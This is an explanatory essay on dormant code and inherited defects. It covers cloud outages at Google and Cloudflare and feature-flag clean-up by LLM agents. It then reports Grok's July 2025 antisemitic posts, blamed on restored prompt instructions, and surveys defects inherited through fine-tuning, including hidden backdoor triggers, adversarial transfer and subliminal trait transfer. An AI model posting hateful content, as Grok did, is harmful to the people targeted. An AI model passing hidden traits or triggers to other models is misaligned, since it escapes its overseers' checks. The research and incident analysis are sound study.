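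Suppose that the faulty branch runs only under a new kind of policy, and that no such policy exists yet. The rollout then causes no crashes in any region, however long the engineers wait. After three billion requests without a crash, a standard statistical rule (divide three by the number of trials) gives 95% confidence that fewer than one request in a billion will fail. That estimate holds only for requests like those in the rollout. If somebody adds a policy that sends every request through the branch, the failure rate goes from zero to 100%. Ariane 4's successful flights were similarly poor evidence that its software would work on Ariane 5.

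Engineers could count how often each new branch runs and not pass a rollout stage until the branch has run at least once. They could also add a test policy in the first region to make the branch run. But a correctly completed policy might not have exposed the fault, because the crash required blank fields.

Google's plan to copy policy data to its regions gradually, with time to check for problems, is a stronger remedy. It stages the change that activates the branch, so the policy of 12 June would have crashed Service Control in a few regions first, even if nobody had thought to test blank fields. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) found that configuration errors caused most of the outages that Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud explained in their own failure reports. It does not show how many of those errors activated unused code, but it suggests that staging only new software leaves a large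 share of the risk unaddressed.

### Cloudflare, 18 November: a file with too many features

Cloudflare carries traffic for other companies' websites and filters out attacks. One of its products uses a machine learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model examines characteristics of the request, called "features" (unrelated to feature flags). According to Cloudflare (2025), a program generates a file of these features every five minutes and sends it to the whole network. Cloudflare's proxy, the program that every request passes through, reserves memory for at most 200 features, and the model was using about 60.

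To build the file, the program queried a database system for a table's columns without specifying which database the table was in. This had worked because the query had access to only one database, `default`. At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare changed permissions so that a second database, `r0`, was also visible, and the same query then returned columns from both. The result was correct, but the program relied on the query listing only columns from `default`, which was an unwritten part of the interface contract.

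The new file had more than 200 features. Cloudflare also says that the file doubled in size, which doesn't quite match, because doubling from about 60 features would give only about 120. ThousandEyes (2025), a network-monitoring company, also reports growth from about 60 to more than 200, but its account relies on Cloudflare's.

The proxy's check on the number of features correctly returned an error, but the program mishandled it. In the programming language Rust, a function that might fail can return either a value or an error. Calling `unwrap` on the result extracts the value, but stops the program if there is an error. Programmers often use it when they believe an error is impossible. That belief was understandable here, because Cloudflare generated the file itself and ordinary versions were 140 features below the limit. A test with 201 features would have exposed the problem.

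Cloudflare was also moving customers from an older proxy to the new one written in Rust. The older proxy kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots could turn away real visitors.

Cloudflare was changing the database permissions gradually, which made the fault harder to diagnose. Each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database answered the query, so the network repeatedly recovered and failed. Engineers at first suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors.

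### Cloudflare, 5 December: an emergency switch on a new kind of rule

Seventeen days later, Cloudflare was protecting customers from a newly disclosed weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites. To do this, its firewall had to examine larger requests, which an internal testing tool could not handle. Engineers didn't need the tool at the time, so they turned it off with a kill switch, an emergency setting that disables a rule. Cloudflare (2025) reports that staff had used the switch several times before and followed the written procedure, but had never used it on a rule of the type "execute".

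A firewall rule selects certain requests and applies an action to them, such as "block" or "log". The action "execute" runs a second set of rules. The fault was in a few lines that collect the results afterwards:

1. Normally, running an "execute" rule creates a small object in that rule's record. The object contains a number that shows where to find the second set's results in a list.
2. Later code checks whether the record's action is "execute". If so, it reads the number from the object, finds the results and stores them in the object.
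3. With the kill switch on, the program correctly skipped the rule, so the object did not exist. The record's action was still "execute".
4. The later code tried to read the number from the missing object. This caused an error, and the visitor received an error page instead of the website.

The later code assumed from the rule's type that the rule had run. This assumption held until someone skipped an "execute" rule, and the mistake went unnoticed for many years. Checking that the object existed before reading from it would have prevented the error.

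Each part of this code had probably run many times. The later lines ran whenever an "execute" rule did, and the skipping code ran when staff used the kill switch on other rules. A line-coverage tool could therefore have reported complete coverage even if no test had applied the kill switch to an "execute" rule. The Cassandra fault that needed two unusual conditions in the same table was hard to find for a similar reason. But Cloudflare's combinations were much easier to list. The four actions it names (block, log, skip and execute), each with the switch on or off, give only eight cases.

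The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. They all used the older proxy, written in Lua, with a standard set of firewall rules. The replacement code in Rust did not have the error, and Cloudflare says that languages with strong type systems prevent this kind of mistake. That is fair for a missing object, but the proxy that crashed in November was written in Rust. Rust made its programmers handle a possible error, and they used `unwrap`, which stops the program if the error occurs.

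In a follow-up published in May 2026, Cloudflare attributes both outages to code that assumed its inputs would always be valid. The company now bans `unwrap` from almost all code except tests, and uses AI reviewers to enforce this and other coding rules. It says enforcing the rules earlier would have prevented both outages. The claim is convincing for November, because a reviewer can find every `unwrap` mechanically. It is less convincing for December, when the faulty code was already years old. The relevant coding rule tells programmers to check that whatever a service depends on is in the expected state, but a reviewer would still have had to realise that a skipped rule leaves no object behind.

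### Why Google wanted a flag and Knight had one too many

Google named the lack of a feature flag as one of the faults behind its outage, and said that a flag would have exposed the problem in staging. But a flag helps with this kind of fault only if somebody makes the faulty code run while few customers depend on it. If the policy with blank fields had arrived while the flag was off, engineers could have turned the checks on for a few internal projects, seen the crash and stopped. If they had instead turned the flag on everywhere in early June, when no policy used the new code, they would have seen nothing wrong, and the policy would have caused the same outage on 12 June.

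The checks were on unless someone pressed the red button. Pressing it could shorten an outage, but a flag that is off by default can prevent an outage from affecting most customers. Google now intends to put every change to its critical programs behind such a flag.

Knight's loss is consistent with Google's conclusion, because Google wanted a flag for a rollout that engineers were watching, whereas Knight's flag had been obsolete for nine years. But a rollout flag can become like Knight's if nobody removes it, and Google's policy will create many more flags. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a test for AI agents that keep online services running, treats hidden defects switched on by a flag as a separate type of fault. These defects, which include a memory leak and a failing checkout, make up 10 of its 700 faults, but its designers chose that number, so it does not measure how common such defects are.

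### How stale flags accumulate

Developers eventually remove most flags. Tërnava found that Kubernetes developers added 603 flags over eight and a half years and removed 448 (74%), while GitLab's added 3,442 over five years and removed 3,038 (88%). The Kubernetes percentage is probably too high because some of the apparent additions and removals came from developers rearranging the same file, including more than a hundred when they alphabetized the flags in April 2022.

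Eight of the active flags in Kubernetes (5%) and 25 of those in GitLab (6%) had already lasted longer than any removed flag. One Kubernetes flag, for reducing an idle program to zero running copies, had been in its first experimental stage since 2019.

*An Extended Model of Software Configuration* (2022) summarises research on 12 Python projects in which developers removed 75% of flags within 49 weeks. Some of the rest stayed much longer than the developers had intended.

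Developers generally know they should remove old flags but give other work priority. *Software Development with Feature Toggles* (2019) describes teams that schedule a clean-up task whenever they create a flag. One developer said of this work that "it's always next week". The messaging company Slack makes developers choose a removal date when they create a flag and alerts them if they miss it. The alerts keep developers from forgetting the work, but they still have to find time to do it.

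The numbers are much larger at DoorDash, a food-delivery company. Chandratre and Datar (2026), in *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, report more than 56,000 flags, with about 2,300 added every month. In May 2026, 1,659 were stale by the company's definition, which includes any flag still in the code after 90 days without a change, unless it is on an exceptions list or already marked as retired. DoorDash estimates that removing one by hand takes one to two hours, so clearing the backlog would take 1,659 to 3,318 hours.

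### Removing flags automatically

The ride-hailing company Uber built an early tool for removing stale flags, called Piranha. *Introducing Piranha* (Barik, Ramanathan and Sridharan, 2020) reports that the tool had removed about 2,000 of them. Given a flag and its final value, Piranha replaces the program's checks of the flag with that value. If the value is "on", it keeps the code for "on" and deletes the alternative, along with tests of the deleted behaviour. It then sends the change to the flag's author for approval.

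Piranha's fixed rules about how code is written do not fit every company's software. At DoorDash, a flag's name, the call that reads its value and the decision based on that value are usually in three different files. Removing a flag often involves three to 20 files. Some flags also contain text or numbers instead of "on" or "off".

Several companies now use language models for the parts of flag removal that fixed rules cannot handle. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) explains that tests at Google often refer to a flag by a slightly different name, so an ordinary search misses them. A language model first marks the matching names in the tests. It then deletes the flag and any code left unused, and other tools check that the program still builds and passes its tests. The hardest cases are tests that involve several flags, which a person sometimes has to finish.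 The paper gives no success rate for removing flags. Duolingo has also built an agent that its engineers can start from an internal web page.

DoorDash has published more detailed results. One AI agent looks up the flag's live value and finds the code that uses it. After an engineer confirms the value, another agent edits the code, runs the tests and submits the change for review. The live value is essential because the code may contain a different default. If the default in the code is "off" but DoorDash has turned the feature on for all its customers, a tool that read only the code would delete the live feature and restore the old behaviour. The engineer's check also helps when someone has abandoned an experiment halfway, since the flag then has no single correct value.

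Of the agents' 50 most recent flag removals, engineers accepted 31 on the first attempt and 14 after a small revision. The other five needed substantial help from an engineer, and in each of them the agents had left some unused code at the end of a long chain of files. The agents succeeded with all six simple flags, 17 of 18 medium ones and 22 of 26 complex ones. On average, a removal took 13.8 minutes and cost $4.79 in model fees, so clearing the whole backlog would cost about $8,000, plus the engineers' time for checking and reviewing.

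The first-attempt rate of 62% is no better than Piranha's, whose changes Uber's developers accepted without edits 65% of the time in its first year and a half. The comparison is unfair, though, because DoorDash's agents handled code that Chandratre and Datar say Piranha could not. The main advance seems to be that a tool can now clean up a wider range of code and correct its own work when asked.

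Chandratre and Datar saw no new bugs in the 50 changes and conclude that the agents' weakness is incomplete removal, not incorrect code. Fifty changes are too few to rule out incorrect code. By the same rule as in the rollout example, no failures in 50 removals is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 6%, or about 100 faulty removals across the 1,659 stale flags. Engineers would probably catch some of these in review.

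### Deleting dormant code or exercising it

Deleting dormant code is the safest choice when nobody will want to run it again, as with Power Peg. Developers can usually recover the deleted code from the project's history. Dormant code left in place remains a risk, and Barik and colleagues note that an error in the system that manages flags could make supposedly unreachable code run.

Deletion can also go wrong, particularly when a program does it without review. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes an automatic task that was meant to remove blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. The task requested a list of blocks awaiting deletion but left the `pending_delete` setting blank. The server ignored the blank setting and returned every block, and the task started deleting them. An engineer stopped it after 50 minutes,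 when about 1,100 blocks had gone offline. Full recovery took until late that evening.

The faulty task had been in Cloudflare's code for 15 days but first ran in live service on the day of the outage. Engineers had tested the steps a customer would follow to remove a block, but not the task running by itself. Cloudflare had written the task to replace risky manual work, as part of its response to the 2025 outages. DoorDash's approach is safer because its agents propose deletions for an engineer to approve.

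Some dormant code has to stay. Error handling, backup procedures and emergency switches are needed when normal operation fails, but they can look unnecessary. Barik and colleagues point out that a kill switch may look exactly like a stale flag, because the feature it controls is on for everyone and nobody has changed the setting for months. Uber lets a flag's author reject its proposed removal, but this works only if the author is still at the company and remembers what the flag is for.

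A team that keeps such code needs to run it regularly. This takes time and carries some risk, so it makes sense only for code that somebody would need. If nobody would restore an old version of a feature, deleting it is better than testing it every month.

### Testing an emergency switch

An emergency switch is rarely used but must work immediately when needed. Google's red button did so in June. Cloudflare planned to add more global kill switches after its November outage, but in December an existing one caused its next outage. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a post on a blog about software failures, still strongly favours kill switches, but warns that every feature added for reliability makes a system more complex and can create unforeseen ways to fail. The warning is reasonable, though testing the switch on each type of rule could have found this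 fault.

Such a test should run first where it cannot affect customers, and then on a small share of live traffic. Engineers would turn each type of rule off and on, checking that the rule stops and everything else continues. They would have to repeat the test after changes to the rules or the switch, because an earlier success is little evidence that the switch works for a type of rule added since.

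Kill switches are awkward to test live because they should take effect everywhere within seconds in an emergency, and a fault in the switch would spread just as fast. The shutdown on 5 December was not urgent, since the testing tool had no effect on customers. Engineers could have turned the tool off on a few machines first, and the errors there would have revealed the problem. If routine shutdowns used a slower route, each one would be a small test of the switch, and the fast route would still be available for emergencies. Cloudflare has since built a system called Snapstone that can release settings gradually, including the kind of control flag involved in December.

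Staff also need access to the switch. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that in both outages the company's security systems prevented employees from using the tools they needed. Cloudflare has since created backup access for 18 important services, and on 7 April 2026 more than 200 employees practised emergency procedures. An exercise like this tests whether people can get in and know what to do, but not whether a switch works on every type of rule.

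Engineers also have to test automatic fallbacks by deliberately supplying a bad file or making a check fail. If Cloudflare's bot detector now receives a file it can't read, it should keep using the previous one, and if that is unavailable, it should let traffic through. Google plans to let requests continue when a quota check fails. These are sensible ways to keep a service available, although they may admit some bots or let customers exceed their quotas.

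## Grok, July 2025: deprecated instructions return

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks for hours, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Its maker, Elon Musk's company xAI (now part of SpaceX), blamed an update that had brought back old instructions. If so, the dormant part was a few sentences of English. Critics suspected that the cause was the model itself, or other instructions that xAI had deliberately added only days earlier.

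### The update of 7 July

X users prompt Grok by tagging @grok in a post, and it often answers in a public post of under 450 characters (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Before the model writes an answer, xAI's software assembles its input, which includes the system prompt and the posts it is answering.

xAI published its explanation late on 11 July, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces much of it. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated an "upstream code path" for the bot, presumably part of the software that prepares the model's input. The update unexpectedly restored a set of deprecated instructions, meaning ones that xAI had retired but not deleted. They stayed active for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot.

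Sixteen hours after 11 p.m. Pacific time is 3 p.m., or 6 p.m. on the US east coast, which matches Czopek's report that at about 6 p.m. eastern the bot called its earlier posts an error. xAI says it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July. If that means morning in California, the bot kept posting for at least three hours while engineers investigated, much as Knight's router kept trading while staff looked for the fault.

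The explanation does not cover what the update was for, or why the old instructions were still in the code.

### How the instructions could make the bot echo extremists

To find the responsible text, xAI ran ablations, in which engineers remove one part of a system at a time and see whether the problem goes away. It blamed three instructions:

- to "tell it like it is" and not be afraid to offend "politically correct" people
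- to understand the "tone, context and language" of a post and reflect them in the reply
- to reply "just like a human", keep it engaging and not repeat what the post had already said.

The first instruction removes a reason to hold back. The second makes the tone of the reply follow the tone of the post, which calls for cheerful remarks in a cheerful thread about football and contempt for Jews in a thread full of it. The third rules out a bland summary of the post, so the model has to add something, and in a thread of the latter kind it would most likely add more contempt.

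The effect can also build up, because each reply becomes part of the model's next input. xAI said the instructions reinforced earlier "user-triggered leanings" in a thread, including hate speech. In a case Czopek describes, an account using the name Cindy Steinberg had called children killed in a Texas flood "future fascists", and Grok remarked that people with such surnames kept turning up in left-wing activism. When a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler. When another user asked why, it described rounding people up and putting them in camps.

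### Dormant text and dormant code

Dormant code can break when the program around it changes, as happened to Power Peg. An old sentence in a prompt doesn't depend on the surrounding code in this way, except that software still has to put it into the model's input. Any model that reads English can then follow it, even one trained long after the sentence was written. A newer model might follow it more literally than the model it was written for.

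An instruction about tone also applies to every reply, and it can change how the model balances its other instructions. Adding three instructions to a prompt of 20 creates 63 new pairs that might conflict. xAI said the restored lines led the bot to "ignore its core values" in some cases to be engaging, which sounds like a conflict of this kind.

Ordinary programming tools do not report such conflicts. A compiler rejects a call to a function that does not exist, and a type check rejects text where the program expects a number, but both accept a prompt as valid text whatever it says.

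Software can still compare the fixed part of a prompt with the version staff approved without understanding the instructions, and stop before sending the prompt if the two differ. This check would catch three extra sentences. Knight lacked a similar check that compared incoming and outgoing orders.

### What Grok posted before the update

The restored instructions cannot explain everything the bot posted that week. On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". Two days later, *‘Improved’ Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood’s ‘Jewish executives’* (Ha, 2025) noted that he had not said what the improvements were. By then the bot had already repeated an antisemitic trope. When a user asked whether a particular group ran Hollywood and put subversive themes into films, Grok answered yes and named "Jewish executives", according to The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot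 Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade*. eWeek reports that in June Grok had described claims of "Jewish control" as antisemitic.

Something had therefore changed before the update of 7 July. One possible cause is a public change to Grok's system prompt, in which xAI added instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid well-substantiated "politically incorrect" claims. Fortune (2025) dates this change to 7 July, while The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* has it in place by 6 July. The Hollywood reply may also predate this change. It was much milder than praise for Hitler, so xAI could be right about 8 July even though its account doesn't explain the earlier replies.

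Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, first guessed that the published lines had caused the problem. He later noted that xAI had blamed different lines, which had never appeared in its published prompts. The Decoder reports that xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line after the incident and restored it on 15 July. Restoring it does not seem to have set off a second outbreak, which offers some support for xAI's account. But Musk had replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July, so the restored line was acting on a different model.

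Engadget also reports that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting. These are hard to explain by xAI's account that the bot was told to mirror posts, since there was no post to mirror. Even in the Steinberg case, Czopek describes the post about the flood as vicious but does not describe it as mentioning Jews. Copying its tone would explain an angry reply, but not the remark about the surname.

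Willison had observed in February that Grok 3 apparently searched X for relevant posts every time it replied, so extremist material could have reached the model from outside the visible thread. Checking whether it did would require xAI's logs.

### Whether the model mattered

xAI gave its fullest defence in August 2025, in a letter to members of the House of Representatives, which Jewish Insider's *Grok’s antisemitic rants the result of ‘unintended update’* describes. Lily Lim, the company's head of legal affairs, called the episode "a bug, plain and simple". She wrote that the fault lay in the software connecting the bot to X, and that the incident involved no change to the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning.

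According to Jewish Insider, the House members had asked a broader question, which was why a reasonable observer should not conclude that the posts reflected patterns in Grok's training data and parameters. An assurance that nobody altered the model does not answer this, because an unaltered component can still be part of the cause, as the faulty conversion in Ariane 5's inertial units was.

Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, argues that a small change to the system prompt cannot push other companies' models into Nazism. Even if the prompt unlocked the behaviour in Grok, he says, that suggests xAI takes a looser approach to safety. He presents no test, but it is reasonable to expect a well-trained model to keep refusing hateful requests when instructed only to match a user's tone.

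Musk's remarks do not settle whether the fault lay in the model or in its instructions. He said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which could describe either. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler* reports that he later blamed "a system prompt regression", in line with xAI's account. His complaint about "far too much garbage" in foundation models, quoted in Raw Story's *'Far too much garbage'*, dates from June and concerned any model trained on uncorrected data. It shows that he wanted to retrain Grok, but it does not explain what happened in July.

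xAI's first public statement fits less well with its later account. In Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), the company refers to training and says that X's users help it to "update the model". But xAI issued that statement within hours of the posts, probably before it knew the cause.

Some people suspected that xAI had retrained the model on the "divisive facts" that Musk had asked X users to send him in June. Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* points out that retraining is expensive, but says a badly worded prompt and new training data probably both contributed. KEYT reports that xAI froze the bot's account on X but left Grok available in a private tab. This is slight evidence against retraining, because xAI would have had reason to shut down both if it had believed the model itself was at fault.

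### An experiment that would separate the explanations

xAI could replay the threads of 8 July, with the full input that the model received, and change one thing at a time. If the extremist replies largely stopped, whatever had changed must have contributed to them.

| Suspected cause | What to change in the replay |
|---|---|
| Restored instructions | Remove the three lines |
| Published prompt | Remove the "politically incorrect" line but keep the other three |
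| Retraining in early July | Use the June version of Grok with the same input |
| Weak safety training | Use other companies' models with the same input |

The causes do not exclude each other, so more than one of these changes could stop the replies. xAI's ablations correspond to the first row. The company named the lines it held responsible, but did not say how many threads it had replayed or how often the replies were still offensive with those lines removed. The August letter added assurances but no data.

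The New York Times ran the closest thing to an independent test, which The Decoder summarises. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions through xAI's programming interface, using system prompts the company had published on different dates. By 11 July, the prompt changes had shifted Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, though it still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A version sold to businesses without these prompts gave much more neutral answers.

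This is good evidence that a few lines of prompt can shift Grok's politics a long way, and that the slant did not come from the model alone. It can't confirm xAI's explanation of 8 July, because the lines xAI blamed were not in the published prompts. The questions also came from a survey organisation, and a model that answers those neutrally might still join in with a hateful thread. xAI has since discontinued Grok 3, so outsiders would need its help to run the full experiment.

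Legislators have learned little more. In July 2025, Rosen, Lankford and colleagues asked xAI whether its testing before the May and July updates had shown any sign of antisemitism and, if so, why it had released the updates (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). An answer would have helped to establish when the problem began. Senator Rosen later complained that xAI had "failed to answer any of our questions" (Office of Senator Jacky Rosen). That September, Senator Warren wrote to the Pentagon to ask who would be accountable if Grok failed there (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags*, 2025). No regulator or court appears to have published the logs or the results of the ablations.

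### What the repair can prevent

xAI said it had removed the deprecated code and "refactored the entire system", meaning that it had reorganised the software. It also said it would publish the bot's new system prompt on the code-sharing site GitHub. Lim's letter added that the company had introduced further tests before release.

Deleting the old instructions is the most dependable of these measures, because an update cannot restore text that no longer exists. It does not address other leftover instructions, unless the reorganisation removed those too, and it does not prevent someone from adding a well-meant new instruction with the same effect, such as "match the user's style".

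xAI had been publishing Grok's prompt since May, so outsiders could already criticise it. That month, an employee's unauthorised change had made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI promised to stop staff from modifying the prompt without review. By xAI's account, the instructions returned in July through a change to the surrounding code. A rule about editing the prompt could easily miss such a change, and the published prompt did not show it. The bipartisan letter, also published by Senator John Hickenlooper's office, asked what checks xAI had introduced after May.

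Willison notes that xAI updated the published prompts by hand, and recommends publishing each one automatically when it goes live. This would make the public copy more reliable, as long as it included the complete text sent to the model. Readers would still not see a bad instruction until it was in use.

Engineers could catch a deprecated instruction earlier by testing the fully assembled input before release and including hostile threads in the tests. Lim wrote that xAI already carried out "extensive evaluations" before any update. Either those evaluations did not cover this update, or they did not include the kind of thread that triggered the failure.

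The repair also could not undo what Grok had already posted. Days later, when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the viral "MechaHitler" meme and gave that as its answer. In response, xAI added another instruction to the prompt, telling the model not to trust outside sources about its identity.

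## What fine-tuned models inherit from a reused checkpoint

xAI could delete Grok's retired instructions because they were ordinary text. A bad habit that a model picked up in training is spread over a great many parameters, and a developer who fine-tunes that model's checkpoint usually has no list of its habits. The new model may therefore keep defects that nobody wanted. It may also lose something valuable, such as the refusal to help with harmful requests.

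### Why a defect can survive training

Fine-tuning starts from the old parameters and adjusts them in small steps. At each step, the training program measures the error on some of the new data, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect that error, and moves each parameter in the direction that reduces it. A parameter that has no effect on the error does not change.

Take a toy model that predicts a delivery time in minutes from the distance in kilometres and a second input, snow, which is 1 on snowy days and 0 on others:

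`time = a × distance + b × snow`

The original model has `a` = 3 and `b` = -10, so it wrongly predicts that snow speeds up deliveries. A firm fine-tunes it on records from a city without snow, where deliveries take two minutes per kilometre. Each training step corrects `a` in proportion to the error times the distance, and `b` in proportion to the error times the snow input. The snow input is always zero in these records, so training brings `a` to 2 but leaves `b` at -10. The model now predicts every delivery time in the new data correctly. If the firm then uses it in a town where snow adds ten minutes, it predicts 10 minutes for a snowy ten-kilometre trip that takes 30.

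In real networks, most parameters affect many outputs, and few receive no correction at all. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2023) still give essentially the same explanation for inherited defects in *Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering*. The new dataset is usually small, so training hardly changes the parameters that are irrelevant to it. In their example, a developer fine-tunes an image classifier with 1,000 categories, 59 of them birds, to recognise 200 kinds of bird. Most of the old parameters remain, including those that had nothing to do with birds.

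*Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) compares Llama 3.1 with Foundation-Sec, a cybersecurity model that shares its architecture, on commands written in the scripting language PowerShell. Fine-tuning had strengthened parts of a mechanism that Llama already had and tied it to particular words, rather than building a new detector for these commands.

Many developers leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small addition called an adapter. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, LoRA trains two thin tables whose product has the same shape, and adds that product to the original. The width of the thin tables is the adapter's rank. At rank 16, they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in the full table. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter. The choice of method affects what a model inherits and what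 it loses.

### Altered images, social bias and faulty tokens

An adversarial example is an input, typically an image, altered slightly to make a model produce a wrong output. An example that works against a public model will often work against a model fine-tuned from it. ReMoS, a tool from 2022, was designed to reduce this inherited vulnerability by estimating which parameters mattered to the new task and discarding others before fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues argue that such methods keep too many irrelevant parameters, and they later built SeaM to remove more of them.

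*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment with 352 image classifiers trained from 21 public "backbones", the part of an image model that developers reuse. When only a classifier's new final layers had been trained, images altered using a sibling model fooled it nearly as well as images altered with full access to the classifier itself. Training all the parameters made these attacks much less effective, but another attack, which needed only the public backbone, worked well against both kinds of classifier.

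Arakelyan and colleagues also report that their attacks beat a strong method that uses no information about the target's origins. The comparison favors their attacks, because they let the other method query the target only ten times per image, although they say such methods need between 1,000 and 100,000 queries.

The evidence on social bias is more mixed. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. For each of 40 occupations, it measured how much more often a model chose that occupation for sentences with a male pronoun than for sentences with a female one. The correlation between the base and fine-tuned scores was above 0.98 for the Mistral and Falcon models.

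A correlation this high shows that the pattern of bias survived, but the bias may still have weakened. If a model's scores for three occupations are +40, +20 and -10, and fine-tuning halves them to +20, +10 and -5, the correlation between the old and new scores is 1. Sivakumar and colleagues found that instruction tuning partly reduced the bias. They make no claim about cause, and two models trained on similar text could share a bias without one inheriting it from the other.

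Earlier studies of fine-tuning mostly found that little bias transferred. Sivakumar and colleagues point out that these studies usually tested an older kind of model that fills in missing words, and measured bias differently before and after training. *From Global to Local* (2025) cites one study in which old biases reached a fine-tuned vision model only if the new data was scarce or itself biased. This fits the delivery model, where a few snowy days in the new records would have begun to correct `b`.

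A third kind of defect is in the vocabulary. Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each token has its own set of parameters. Fine-tuning normally keeps the tokenizer. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. The models failed at least one of these tests on between 12% and 20% of the tokens. Language models find counting characters hard even with ordinary words, but in each model at least 70% of the faulty tokens also caused errors in repeating or spelling. When a user asked about "fortawesome", which is a single token, one model described a game about building forts, but it correctly described "fort awesome" as a library of icons.

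Models that share a tokenizer can still have different faults. Two Llama 3.1 models have the same 128,256 tokens, but 22,026 failed in the smaller model and 15,878 in the larger. The difference must come from the models' parameters. The experiment did not track faulty tokens through fine-tuning, but a token that never appears in the fine-tuning data is in much the same position as `b`, so many faults probably remain after fine-tuning.

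The same reasoning applies to triggers an attacker has hidden in a pretrained model, because developers often freeze the reused part or adjust it only slightly, as *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) notes.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when that output seems to have nothing to do with the trait. They called this subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the standard experiment:

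1. A system prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues thousands of short number sequences, for example answering "192, 437, 362" with "654, 823, 571".
3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. A "student", which starts from the same base model, trains on the remaining sequences without seeing the system prompt.
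5. The researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names owls and may also mention them in answers to everyday questions. Cloud and colleagues got this result reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and less consistently with open models. It did not occur in their tests when the teacher and student had different base models.

A two-parameter model shows how this is possible. Let its numerical output be `a + b` and its preference for owls be `b`, with both parameters starting at zero. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises `b` to 1, so its numerical output also rises to 1. The student starts from zero and trains only to output 1. Both parameters affect that output equally, so training raises each to 0.5. The student now has half the teacher's preference for owls, although its training never measured that preference.

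The shared starting point matters because the student has to connect numbers and owls the same way the teacher does. If a different base model calculates its number as `a - b`, training it to output 1 moves `a` to 0.5 and `b` to -0.5, and the model ends up disliking owls.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let Δ be the small change that training made to the teacher's parameters, and let J be a table of how much each output changes when each parameter changes, measured at the shared starting point. The teacher's outputs then change by approximately JΔ. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its parameters change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size and Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged. To see whether this step points in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

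`Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²`

The right-hand side is a square times a positive number, so it cannot be negative. The student's first step therefore goes partly in the teacher's direction, unless the teacher's change had no effect on the outputs the student is trained on. The content of the training data enters the argument only through J, which is why training on numbers can pass on the teacher's preference for owls.

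The proof covers a small step close to the starting point. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains that the proof does not guarantee that a long training run stays aligned once the teacher has moved far from that point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) makes the same point about the student's later steps. The theorem establishes that transfer is possible, but experiments are needed to measure how much occurs.

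*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes one such experiment with a small network for recognising handwritten digits. Besides one output for each of the ten digits, the network had extra "ghost" outputs with no assigned meaning. One copy of the network, the teacher, learned to classify digits. Another copy, the student, started from the same initial parameters and trained only to reproduce the teacher's ghost outputs on images of random noise. The student learned to recognise digits without seeing a digit or a label.

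### What the transfer depends on

Researchers have since disagreed about when subliminal learning happens. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was strongest at intermediate adapter ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning. They concluded that it was a fragile by-product of LoRA.

Feng and colleagues correct the first finding. Adapters of different ranks need different step sizes, and once they tuned the step size for each rank, transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. The 87% is closer to a worst case than a typical result, because they report results at the step size that gave the strongest transfer.

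LoRA was also not essential. Feng and colleagues could strengthen the transfer with a penalty that kept the parameters close to their old values, or by using more data. The penalty's effect is awkward for developers, who might reasonably expect that keeping a model close to its original state would protect it from unwanted changes.

Other experiments have relaxed the condition that both models share a base. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used families of small models that differ in known ways. For each pairing, they counted the students that gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did, and measured how much the probability had risen.

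| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
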